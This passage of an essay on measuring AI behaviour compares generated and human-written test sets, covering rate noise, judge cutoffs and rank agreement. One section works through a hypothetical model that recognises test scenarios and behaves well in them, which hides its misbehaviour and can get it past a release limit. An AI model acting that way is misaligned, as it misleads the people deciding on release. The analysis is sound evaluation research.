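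Misbehaviour in ordinary use can be far rarer than 3%. Williams and colleagues found disallowed depictions of graphic violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. At that rate, a tester would need about 22,000 runs to expect three cases, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That many runs is enough to discover the behaviour but too few to measure its rate precisely, because if exactly three cases turned up, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 40 per 100,000.

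Comparing two sets takes even more data, because both counts are noisy. If two equal-sized sets each produce about ten cases, chance alone will make their rates differ by more than a factor of 2.4 about one time in twenty. With about a hundred cases each, that factor falls to 1.3, but at a rate of 13.7 per 100,000, a hundred cases would take 730,000 runs on each set.

A language model can write thousands of scenarios but people rarely do, so the size of the human-written set usually limits how precisely the two rates can be compared. Gupta and colleagues list existing tests for behaviours like those they study, including one with 17 environments and another with 110 prompts. A model that passed all 110 prompts could still show the behaviour at a rate of nearly 3%. Repeating the same prompts would not help much, because when Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, some consistently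 produced the behaviour and others consistently did not.

One way around this problem is to test mainly in situations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct the measured rate, as Williams and colleagues suggest for extremely rare failures. If all the violent responses came from 1% of situations, a tester who sampled only those situations would expect three cases in about 220 runs, and could divide the resulting rate by 100 to get the overall rate. But any error in the 1% figure would carry over to the corrected rate, and the test would miss any misbehaviour outside the chosen situations.

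Noise affects common behaviours as well. Bland and Altman point out that even a perfect new instrument will disagree with an old one that gives inconsistent readings. If a tester drew two fresh samples of 100 scenarios per model from the same source as the human-written set in the invented table, the mean absolute error between them would be about 2.7 points on average. Set 2's error of 1.5 points is already below that, so a tester could not show at this sample size that a generated set was any closer.

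### Where the cutoff falls

All of these measures take the behaviour rate as given, but when a judge scores runs on a scale, the rate depends on the tester's cutoff. Suppose one model gets the following scores on two sets, over enough runs to make noise negligible.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written set | 46% | 18% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
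| Generated set | 30% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

*Invented figures. Each is the share of runs that received the score.*

With the cutoff of 7 that Gupta and colleagues use, the model's rate is 9% on both sets. With a cutoff of 6, the rate is 13% on the human-written set and 20% on the generated one. With a cutoff of 8, the rates are 6% and 3%. The same generated scenarios can therefore overestimate, match or underestimate the rate on the human-written set, depending on the cutoff. The full spread of scores shows that this happens because the generated scenarios elicit more borderline behaviour and less severe behaviour.

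Average scores don't depend on a cutoff, and Gupta and colleagues' tool can report them too. Here the average is 2.67 for the human-written set and 3.25 for the generated one. But a model that always scores 5 has the same average as one that scores 1 in half its runs and 9 in the other half, and the second is probably more worrying.

A small shift in the judge's scores has the same effect as moving the cutoff. If a judge scored every run one point higher, up to the maximum of 10, the rate on the human-written set at a cutoff of 7 would rise from 9% to 13%, although the judge would still rank the runs in almost the same order. Gupta and colleagues found a rho of 0.86 between their best judge's scores and human scores on 40 transcripts, which supports the judge's ordering but doesn't show that it gives a 7 where a person would. They therefore also compared low, middle and high bands of scores,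 and found that the judge and humans agreed most consistently in the lowest band (1 to 3) and the highest (7 to 10). Runs scored near the cutoff move the rate, so a tester should fix the cutoff before comparing the sets and also report the rates at cutoffs one point lower and one point higher.

### The same number or the same side of a limit

Bland and Altman advise deciding in advance how large a disagreement would be acceptable, which they regard as a matter of judgement about how the measurements will be used. For a test that informs a release decision, the important question may be whether a model's rates on the two sets fall on the same side of a limit.

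With a limit of 10%, Set 2 agrees with the human-written set about all four models. With a limit of 4.5%, Set 2 rejects A and accepts C, while the human-written set does the opposite. Set 2's mean absolute error is still 1.5 points, but the two sets now agree on only two of the four models, and *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far agreement on categories exceeds what chance would produce, is zero. Set 1's rates are 35 points too high on average, but with a limit of 1% it agrees with the human-written set about every model, because both sets put all four above the limit.

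The tolerable error therefore depends on how far a model is from the limit. A generated set could overstate A's 2% almost fivefold without pushing it over 10%, but a model at 9% would go over if its rate were overstated by more than about a tenth. In a test of 100 scenarios, sampling noise alone would put that model above the limit more than a quarter of the time. A tester who reports that two sets agreed about which models passed should also report how many models were close to the limit, since even a crude test would have classified the others correctly.

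## When agreement of one kind implies the other

A generated set that gets every model's rate nearly right must also put models in the right order if their rates are well separated. But a generated set can order every model correctly and still get all of their rates badly wrong.

### What accurate rates guarantee

If a generated set gives every model a rate within *e* of its rate on the human-written set, it preserves the order of any two models whose human-written rates differ by more than 2*e*. Let the two human-written rates be *x* and *y*, where *y* is higher. The first model's generated rate is at most *x* + *e*, and the second's is at least *y* − *e*. The second stays higher if *y* − *e* > *x* + *e*, which is the same as *y* − *x* > 2*e*.

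Set 2's largest error is 3 points, so any two models more than 6 points apart must keep their order. D is 14 points above C, its nearest neighbour, so it had to come last. A, B and C are all within 4 points of one another, so their order is not guaranteed, and set 2 reverses all three pairs.

Models closer than 2*e* can still keep their order. If set 2 had overstated both A and C by 3 points, they would have scored 5% and 9%, in the right order. They swapped because the errors went in opposite directions. *HoloCosm* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, gives a sharper condition for a single pair, which keeps its order if the two models' own errors add up to less than the gap between them. It also warns that a small *average* error doesn't ensure this. Set 2's mean absolute error is 1.5 points, yet A and C swap even though they are 4 points apart, more than twice that error.

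The guarantee weakens as more of the models in a panel have similar scores. If a fraction *q* of the pairs are within 2*e* of each other, at most that fraction can be reversed, so tau is at least 1 − 2*q*. Among the 32 models of the same size that Yauney and colleagues compared on MMLU-Pro, 51% of pairs were within 5 points. A test accurate to within 2.5 points for each of these models would therefore guarantee only that tau is at least about −0.02. This is how the substitute for SWE-bench Verified could be off by 3 points on average and still order pairs less accurately than chance.

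For rare behaviours, the same proof works with ratios. If every generated rate is within a factor *f* of the human-written one, models whose rates differ by more than a factor of *f*² keep their order. With *f* = 2, models that misbehave 1 and 5 times per 100,000 runs on the human-written set keep their order on the generated set, since the first rate can rise to 2 at most and the second can fall only to 2.5. Models at 1 and 3 could switch order, with generated rates of 2 and 1.5.

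### What a correct order leaves open

However, rank agreement does not guarantee rate agreement. A generated set would have a tau of 1 if it gave models A to D rates of 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, or if it gave each model a tenth of its rate on the human-written set.

Real tests can also preserve a ranking when the scores change. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed intact. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) conclude from this and similar studies that ImageNet gives stronger evidence about which classifier is better than about how often a classifier will be wrong elsewhere. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, makes the same distinction. Changing the models'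 decision role moved the scores substantially but largely preserved their order.

### Why order might survive a change of test

A high tau on one panel is only an observation. To expect the same order from a different set of scenarios, a tester needs some reason, and the usual argument has four premises:

1. Both sets measure one underlying tendency, such as readiness to deceive a user.
2. On each set, the behaviour rate rises with that tendency.
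3. The rule linking the rates on the two sets is the same for every model.
4. Sampling noise is small.

If all four conditions hold, then of any two models, the one with more of the tendency misbehaves more often on both sets and has the higher measured rate on each.

The argument comes from *item response theory*, the statistics behind many school and university tests. Its simplest form assumes that each test-taker has a single level of some ability, and that the chance of answering any question correctly rises with that level (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). It therefore predicts that a test-taker with more ability will do better on every question, and so on any selection of questions, whoever wrote them.

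The Rasch model, a particularly simple version, works with *log-odds*. If a model misbehaves with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Applied to misbehaviour, the Rasch model becomes

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = the model's tendency + the scenario's provocativeness.

Suppose the generated scenarios are all more provocative than the human-written ones by 2.5.

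| Model | Human-written rate | Log-odds | Log-odds plus 2.5 | Generated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | −3.89 | −1.39 | 20% |
| B | 4% | −3.18 | −0.68 | 34% |
| C | 6% | −2.75 | −0.25 | 44% |
| D | 20% | −1.39 | 1.11 | 75% |

These are the rates of generated set 1. Its errors looked erratic in percentage points, at 18 for A and 55 for D, but one shift accounts for all of them. (A single shift is exact only if the scenarios within each set are equally provocative. With a mixture, the link between the two sets is some other rising curve, and the order is still safe.)

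### Shared and model-specific distortion

Set 1 has a *shared distortion*, meaning that one rule converts every model's human-written rate into its generated rate. If the rule always converts a higher rate into a higher rate, the models keep the same ranking, however much their rates change. A *model-specific distortion* changes some models' rates more than others'. Two models swap ranks when it raises the lower-ranked model's rate relative to the other's by more than the gap the shared rule leaves between them.

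The 2*e* result therefore applies again once the tester accounts for the shared rule. Set 1's rates differ from the human-written rates by up to 55 points, so the original guarantee is useless. But they are within 0.4 points of the rates predicted by the shift of 2.5, so any models whose predicted rates are more than 0.8 points apart must keep their order.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, uses the same distinction to explain why short versions of a benchmark preserve rankings better than scores. The full score is approximately

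α × short score + β + ε,

where ε differs from agent to agent. The order survives if α is positive and the ε terms are small compared with the gaps between agents. Accurate scores also require α to be near 1 and β near 0. On eight agent benchmarks, the best short versions had an average rho between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on which agents Ndzomga held out. R², which is 1 when a method predicts scores perfectly, ranged from 0.90 down to 0.54. These short versions did have an advantage that generated sets lack, because their tasks came from the full benchmark.

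Scoring errors can distort the measured rates alone or change the ranking as well. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model and it flags real cases more often than other runs, the measured rate rises with the true rate, so the ranking is preserved. If the judge's error rates differ between models, the ranking is guaranteed only under demanding conditions on those errors, according to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025).

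*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) replaced the separate scoring procedures of several cybersecurity benchmarks with a standard one. On one of these benchmarks, MMLU-CS, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at rho = −0.47. All four models specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places, while a general model, Gemma-4, rose six.

Writing more scenarios reduces sampling noise but not a model-specific distortion present in every scenario. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows this for scaffolds, the software through which a model acts as an agent. A scaffold can distort the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. On the benchmarks studied, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

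The same arithmetic applies to a generator whose style suits particular models, for instance those from its own family. Let *V* be the variance between the models' tendencies and *W* the variance of the advantages that one generator gives to particular models. With unlimited scenarios from *k* unrelated generators, the reliability of the ranking approaches

*V*/(*V* + *W*/*k*).

If *W* is half of *V*, a single generator can never get above 0.67, but four could reach 0.89.

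### A different mix of scenarios

The premise that both sets measure one tendency can fail even if every generated scenario is as good as a human-written one. Suppose model P misbehaves in 10% of conversations and 2% of software tasks, while model Q misbehaves in 4% of conversations and 6% of software tasks. The human-written set is three-quarters conversations and one-quarter software tasks, and the generated set has the opposite proportions. P then misbehaves more often than Q on the human-written set (8% versus 4.5%) but less often on the generated set (4% versus 5.5%).

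| Model | Human-written set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Q | 4.5% | 5.5% |

P looks worse than Q on the human-written set and better on the generated one. P's rate minus Q's is 6 points in conversations and −4 in software tasks, a difference of 10 points. Half of the scenarios changed type between the two sets, so the overall gap moved by 5 points, from 3.5 to −1.5.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a similar result for questions whose difficulty varies on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *W* now be the average distance that one test's questions would have to move along this scale to match the other's difficulty mix, and let *L* be the most that the gap between two models can change per unit of difficulty. Changing the mix can move the models' overall gap by at most *L* × *W*, so models further apart than that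 keep their order. If *L* is 50 points and *W* is 0.1, the limit is 5 points. Mismatches of 0.1 or more are common. Ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined were at least that far from an even spread of difficulty.

The ranking of two models is easiest to reverse when their total scores are similar. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Two large models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deduction. The difference between models can also be trivial. Two variants of the smaller Mistral 7B had nearly equal scores on questions about humorous edits to names, but one was about 30 points better when the correct answer was option A, and the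 other was about 35 points better when it was option C. A generator that favoured one position for the correct answer could determine which variant scored higher.

### Floors and ceilings

Rates rise little or not at all with the tendency if the scenarios are so mild that hardly any model misbehaves. Subtracting 4 from the log-odds of models A to D gives rates of 0.04%, 0.08%, 0.12% and 0.46%. These true rates are still in the right order, but a tester with 1,000 scenarios would expect only 0.4 cases from A and 1.2 from C. The two models would tie about a third of the time and appear in the wrong order about one time in eight. If the scenarios could not elicit the behaviour from A, B or C at all, no number of runs would separate them. Extremely provocative scenarios cause the same problem, since adding 8 to the log-odds puts all four models between 98.4% and 99.9%.

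Ndzomga's benchmarks show how much a floor effect can lower rank agreement. Short versions made of tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% ranked agents with an average rho of 0.91. The average was only 0.64 for versions made of the hardest tasks, which most agents failed.

A set that exaggerates misbehaviour can therefore rank models better than one with accurate rates. With 100 scenarios, the human-written set, on which A and B misbehave 2% and 4% of the time, would put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Set 1, on which the rates are 20% and 34%, would do so about 1% of the time.

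For some tendencies, the rate does not rise steadily even in the middle of the range. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. The paper multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, so that success is most likely within a band. A safety test that counted both harmful compliance and needless refusal as failures would have the same property. If the generated set contained more harmless requests than the human-written one, overcautious models would rank lower on it.

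### Models that respond differently to pressure

Two models may both misbehave more as scenarios become more provocative, but at different speeds. Suppose model E misbehaves in 2% of the human-written scenarios and model F in 5%. If the generated scenarios add 3.75 to E's log-odds but only 2 to F's, E's rate becomes 46% and F's 28%. The two sets then rank the models differently, and both rankings are correct, because E misbehaves less than F under mild pressure and more under heavy pressure. Their rates cross at about 13%.

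Differences in steepness between *scenarios*, by contrast, do not change the order of the models. The two-parameter logistic model multiplies the right-hand side of the Rasch formula by a positive number specific to each scenario, so some scenarios separate models more sharply than others. As Luo and colleagues point out, the model with the higher overall level still has the higher probability on every item.

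Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, found a pair like E and F among 125 systems tested on SQuAD, which asks questions whose answers are contained in a passage. Both systems scored 90 on the full test, but one appeared to do better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. When Kovatchev and Lease divided SQuAD into ten parts by difficulty, the ranking of the systems differed significantly from the full-test ranking in seven parts. When they divided it by passage length, the ranking differed significantly in only two. A generator that makes passages longer is therefore less likely to change the ranking than one that makes questions easier.

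### A model that recognises the test

Suppose D recognises 80% of the scenarios in set 1 as tests and never misbehaves in those. Its rate falls from 75% to 15%, which is below A's 20%, so the worst of the four models now looks like the best. Tau falls from 1 to 0, although the set still orders the other three correctly. D would need to recognise only about 74% of the scenarios to overtake A.

If all four models recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in them, their rates would be 4%, 6.8%, 8.8% and 15%, and their order would stay the same. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can thus distort the rates of all models alike or affect some models more than others. A tester who measures it for ranking needs to know how much it differs between models, because a high average alone does not change the order.

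### Why a high tau on old models may not cover a new one

A tau of 1 over 30 models means that no distortion was large enough to reverse any pair of them. The next model may still recognise more tests, respond more sharply to pressure, or behave so well that the generated set cannot separate it from its neighbours. Adding that model to the panel might not reveal the problem, because tau over the 31 models would still be 0.87 even if the new model ranked worst on the human-written set and best on the generated one.

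The error can affect a release decision. Suppose a new model has a rate of 40% on set 1. If the rule that held for A to D also holds for this model, it ranks between B and C, and its human-written rate is between 4% and 6%. But if it recognised a third of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those, its rate in the rest would be 60%, which corresponds to about 11% on the human-written set. A developer who relied on the rule and had a limit of 10% would release a model that should have failed, and would make the same mistake using a conversion fitted to the old models' rates.

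Gradual change seems less dangerous. When Ndzomga predicted the rank of each newly submitted agent from a short benchmark chosen with earlier agents, the best methods still had an average rho of 0.90. But the record for the largest benchmark covered only three and a half months, and after a large jump in capability, results on the short version could stop predicting rank on the full one. Ndzomga therefore recommends running the full benchmark occasionally. The equivalent for a generated set is to run each substantially new model on at least some human-written scenarios.

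## Evidence from capability benchmarks

The most direct way to compare generated and human-written tests is to have language models write a counterpart to an existing benchmark, then run the same set of models on both. Several teams have done this for capabilities such as answering exam questions and sorting documents by subject. In most of their results, the models ranked in roughly the same order on both tests but their scores differed, in one subject by 36 points. In the rest, the order changed too, and the likely causes vary by study.

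### Exam questions rebuilt from Wikipedia

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns a collection of documents into a test. Several language models write questions and answers about each passage and quote the text that supports each answer. The tool then discards near-duplicates and any questions whose quotations don't match the passage. To check the tool, Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to rebuild seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran eight models on both versions.

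When scores are averaged over the seven subjects, the eight models rank in the same order on the human-written and generated versions (rho = 1). The average score fell from 73% on the human-written questions to 65% on the generated ones, so Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as harder. Their results for individual subjects are more mixed.

| Subject | Original questions | Generated questions | Rho |
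|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% | 0.88 |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.93 |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% | 0.81 |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% | 0.98 |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% | 0.93 |
| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% | 0.92 |
| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.93 |

*Average score of the eight models, and rank agreement between the two versions of each subject, calculated from the scores that Shashidhar and colleagues published.*

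The generated questions were harder than the original ones in four subjects and easier in three. On the generated questions, the models appear weak in social science and strong in anatomy, the reverse of their results on the original questions. But within every subject, the models ranked in much the same order on both sets.

Subjects became harder or easier by different amounts, which also explains why rho was only 0.30 when Shashidhar and colleagues correlated all 56 combinations of model and subject at once. That calculation compares one model's social science score with another's anatomy score, so uneven changes in difficulty lower rho even if the models' ranking within each subject stays the same.

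The two largest drops seem more likely to come from faulty questions than from harder ones. Six of the eight models scored between 48% and 53% on the generated social science questions, after scoring between 83% and 92% on the originals. Strong and average models would get such similar scores if a large share of the questions had wrong or ambiguous answers. Human reviewers judged about 85% of the tool's questions on other documents valid, so some faults are likely, but a 15% fault rate would be too low to explain a drop this large.

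The perfect rho owes something to luck. On the generated questions, the models in second, third and fourth place averaged 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, and each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A fresh batch of questions could easily have swapped two of them. (The averages printed in the study's results table don't match its rows and would break the perfect agreement. Recomputing them from the rows restores it.)

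### Reading questions from twelve datasets

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new questions about 100 passages from each of 12 question-answering datasets. They then tested 13 models on the new questions and on the human-written ones. When they pooled multiple-choice questions from five generating models, the rank correlation (rho) between the models' scores on the two sets was 0.91.

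They also report a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the scores and treat it as a measure of how well the absolute scores agree, but correlation doesn't measure agreement, for the reasons Bland and Altman gave. The paper's plots do show that the models scored slightly higher on the generated questions.

The human-written set in this comparison was partly machine-made. Many of the original questions made sense only with their source passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so the language model Llama 4 Maverick reworded them to stand alone and supplied wrong answer options where the dataset had none. This could have made the two sets more alike. Majurski and Matuszek got nearly the same results when two other models did the rewording, but all three models may have changed the questions in similar ways.

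Agreement was weaker when the tested models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from four options. Rho fell to 0.61, which for 13 models means that roughly a quarter of the pairs changed order. In a separate check, Majurski and Matuszek rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from openly licensed textbooks and got a rho of 0.83. They read 120 of those questions and found errors in nine. At that error rate, a model that always gave the correct answer would score about 92.5%.

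### How closely two human-made sets agree

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides a comparison for these figures by measuring how well two human-made sets agree on a library task. Language models wrote 62,899 documents on assigned subjects. Bommarito then tested 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The test measured how well a simple classifier could use those numbers to identify each document's subject from 21 Library of Congress classes. Bommarito also tested the same 24 models on two human-made collections, one of passages from old books and one of catalogue records.

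The models' rankings on the generated documents were similar to their rankings on the books (rho 0.87, 95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and somewhat less similar to those on the catalogue records (rho 0.77, 0.43 to 0.96). The correlation between the two human-made collections was higher (rho 0.96, 0.86 to 0.99), so each appears to be a better substitute for the other than the generated set is. The intervals are wide, however, and Bommarito does not treat the difference as established.

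Bommarito then fixed a rule before extending the comparison to three other tasks: searching for documents, grouping them, and judging whether two share a subject. Agreement would count as confirmed if rho was at least 0.6, with an interval above zero, against both human-made collections on at least three of the four tasks. All four passed, with rho between 0.77 and 0.95. Fixing the rule in advance makes this more convincing than most such results, but the 0.6 threshold was lenient, and Bommarito already knew the classification result when setting it. The four tasks also share documents and labels, so their results are not independent confirmations.

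Scores on the generated documents were much higher than scores on the human-made collections. Across 21 of the models, the average F1 score was 80% on the generated documents, 43% on the books and 52% on the catalogue records. (F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and Bommarito averaged it over the 21 classes.) The two human-made collections differ by nine points, so neither would be a good substitute for the other in estimating scores, but the generated set differs from the books by 37 points and from the catalogue records by 28.

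One cause of the 37-point gap between the generated documents and the books is that the generated documents often name their own subject. The name of the subject class appears in the first 200 words of 19% of them, compared with 6% of the book passages. Bommarito deleted all such giveaway words and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words from the same documents. Removing the giveaway words lowered scores by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on the books, while removing random words had almost no effect. The models' rankings before and after the giveaway words were removed correlated at 0.987. Giveaway words therefore distort all the models' scores in nearly the same way, but they explain only a small part of the gap.

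### Generated questions that were too easy or simply wrong

In Gill and colleagues' reading tests, the generated questions were easier than the human-written ones for both DROP and CondaQA, but only the generated DROP questions kept the order of all five models. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place on the human-written questions (69.8%) to first on the generated ones (84.1%). Llama 3.3's score hardly changed, from 81.0% to 81.4%, but it dropped from first to third. Six of the ten pairs of models reversed order, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.2.

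Gill and colleagues had already removed invalid questions, so those did not cause the reversal. They suspect that the generated questions follow regular patterns, and note that their prompts broke the writing task into small steps, which may have made the questions simpler as well as more often valid. Simpler questions may have helped some models more than others. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. However, the five models' scores on the human-written questions spanned only 11 points, so sampling noise could have produced some of the swaps.

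Majurski and Matuszek show how much depends on the model that writes the questions.

| Generating model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

*Rho between each generated set and the human-written questions, over 13 models, from Majurski and Matuszek.*

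The multiple-choice questions from gpt-4.1-mini were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. This generator wrote very long questions, and Majurski and Matuszek think the extra detail steered models towards the answer. A ceiling effect probably explains why its questions ranked the models less well.

Inaccurate answer keys are probably another reason Llama 3.2 3B did even worse. A checking model rated the smaller generators' keys as noticeably less accurate, and a wrong key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. Capability alone is not a good guide to choosing a generator, since gpt-4.1 did worse than Gemma 3 27B in both formats.

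### Search settings and answer-writing models

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found both outcomes with a single method. They studied chatbots that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. For each of four collections, two public and two belonging to a software company, they compared about 100 human questions with 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

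The first experiment varied only the search. The four versions passed on one passage, up to five, up to ten, or exactly ten however weak the match. The generated and human-written questions ranked these versions similarly, with an average tau of 0.67 to 0.84 on measures that compare the chatbot's answer with a reference answer. The second experiment kept the search fixed and varied which of five models wrote the answers. The two sets of rankings often disagreed, and tau was negative on some measures. In both experiments, the chatbots generally did better on the generated questions than on the human-written ones.

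The first ranking was easy to reproduce because passing on more text helped on most questions of either kind. Almost any reasonable set of questions would have put the versions in about that order. The five answer-writing models don't differ along a single scale like this. One may write short answers and another long ones, and which does better depends on what the questions ask for.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the rankings diverged because the generated and human questions were of different types. Human reference answers averaged 4 words in one collection and 204 in another, while the generated ones were about the same length in every collection. They also suspect that questions written by GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o's style. They tested neither explanation. The rankings also diverged on measures that use no reference answer, so the wording of the reference answers can't be the whole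 cause.

The search experiment also had one failure, an average tau of only 0.08 on a measure of whether the search put the most useful passages first. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, and the top match was usually enough to answer it. People's questions often needed more than one passage, so the weakness of the version that retrieved just one showed up only on the human set.

### Asking for a different order

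A generator can also change the ranking by design. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 propose topics, write a short test on each using reference material such as Wikipedia articles, and then use a model's scores to propose harder topics. They chose topics that were difficult, separated the models and ranked them unexpectedly. They measured how unexpected a ranking was by predicting each model's score from existing benchmarks and correlating the predicted ranking with the actual one.

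This correlation was 0.95 for human-made history tests and 0.61 for generated ones. In mathematics it fell from 0.76 to 0.16. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on human-made economics tests but sixteenth on a generated test about Fordism, the early system of factory mass production. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the generated questions, which is within the usual range for human-made benchmarks. Accurate questions on well-known topics can therefore rank models very differently from the standard tests if the generator chooses the topics.

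### Models that do well on their own questions

If a model writes questions that suit itself, its own rank rises and the other models stay in the same order. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025) found this in tests of translation from less widely used languages into English, which favoured whichever model had written the texts to be translated. The bias grew when that model also scored the translations. It came partly from each model's texts being too similar to one another, and more varied texts seemed to reduce it.

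Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for the model that generated the test material or for its family. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions for Gill and colleagues, yet it gained only 3 points on the generated version of CondaQA and fell from second place to fourth. The two other OpenAI models gained 14 and 11 points, so there may be a family effect, but Llama 3.3 gained the most on DROP. Bommarito had four language models classify the generated documents. Their accuracy on texts from their own family ranged from 5 points lower to 3 points higher than on the rest.

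Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. Bommarito's specifications fixed the correct subject before any model generated text. In the translation tests, the generator chose the content and, in the worst case, also judged the translations. Safety tests often resemble the translation tests, because one model may write the scenario, play the user and judge the outcome. A simple check is to remove the generator and closely related models from the panel and see whether tau rises.

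### Why rankings usually hold up better than scores

The idea that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring their performance predates generated tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka support it with the rebuilt ImageNet described earlier and with ImageNot, a large dataset that Salaudeen and Hardt designed to contrast with ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot. The scores were much lower than on ImageNet, but the algorithms improved on one another by similar amounts. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that engineers need only a stable ranking to track progress.

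ImageNot supports the use of generated tests only indirectly, because its six algorithms were trained on the new images before they were scored, whereas a generated test is given to finished models. It shows that a better learning method remains better on new material. The rebuilt ImageNet is closer evidence on whether a finished model keeps its rank on new questions, because researchers ran already trained classifiers on new photographs.

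Language models rank similarly on generated and human-written questions largely because they differ so much in general ability. In the MMLU scores that Shashidhar and colleagues published, the model ranking on a generated subject has an average rho of 0.91 with the ranking on the human-written questions for the same subject, and 0.90 with the rankings for the six other subjects. For example, the ranking of the eight models on the generated anatomy questions matches their ranking on the original nutrition questions as closely as it matches their ranking on the original anatomy questions.

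Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from a paper on prosthetic hands and another from a paper on AI benchmarks. The two tests ranked models similarly, with a rho of 0.91 for multiple choice and 0.97 for written answers. The 0.97 is well above the rho of 0.61 between generated and human-written questions about the same passages. Generated tests on unrelated topics may therefore resemble each other more than they resemble human-written tests on their own topic, though the two comparisons used different material.

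High rank agreement on a capability test is weak evidence that the generated questions measure the intended subject. It mostly shows that they measure general ability, as almost any well-made set of questions would.

### Whether the argument carries over to behaviour

A generated test of flattery or sabotage would share this robustness only if models differed mainly in one broad tendency to misbehave, as they do in general ability. They might, since a developer that takes more care over safety training could produce models that flatter, cheat and deceive less. But developers can also train against one kind of misbehaviour and overlook another, whereas making a model larger or training it for longer tends to improve its performance in both anatomy and law. The persuasion tests described earlier show that different tests of the same kind of conduct can rank the same models very differently.

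Current models can differ more in cheating rate, measured in log-odds, than the eight models in the MMLU study differed in accuracy. On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra has a cheating rate of 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%, a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. In the MMLU study, the strongest model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 85% on the original questions and the weakest, Llama 2 7B, scored 50%, a gap of 1.7. Noise is a greater obstacle than a lack of spread between models, because cheating rates this low produce few cases.

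Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which noise made the ranking the less reliable result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data to predict life outcomes for American teenagers, including their school grades. All the teams did badly. The best score for grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When researchers redrew the test sample at random, the winning entry for grades changed more than half the time, but the finding that no team could predict grades well did not depend on which entry won.

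The same could easily be true of safety tests of well-behaved models. If five models all misbehave in fewer than 1% of runs, a second test may well confirm that they rarely misbehave but rank them differently. That would reverse the usual advice to trust the ranking rather than the score. However, the rates would agree only if the second test were about as provocative as the first, and makers of safety tests often look for provocative scenarios on purpose. When Li and colleagues set their generator to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse, models complied with 38% of the requests it produced, compared with 28% and 8% for two existing human-made sets.

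Even a stable ranking may not reflect the trait the tester wants to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that to infer an underlying trait from test scores, researchers need a theory of what the trait is and how it shows up in the test. Testers can rely on anatomy questions having right answers, but there is much less agreement about what a "deceptive" model would do in a scenario nobody has tried.

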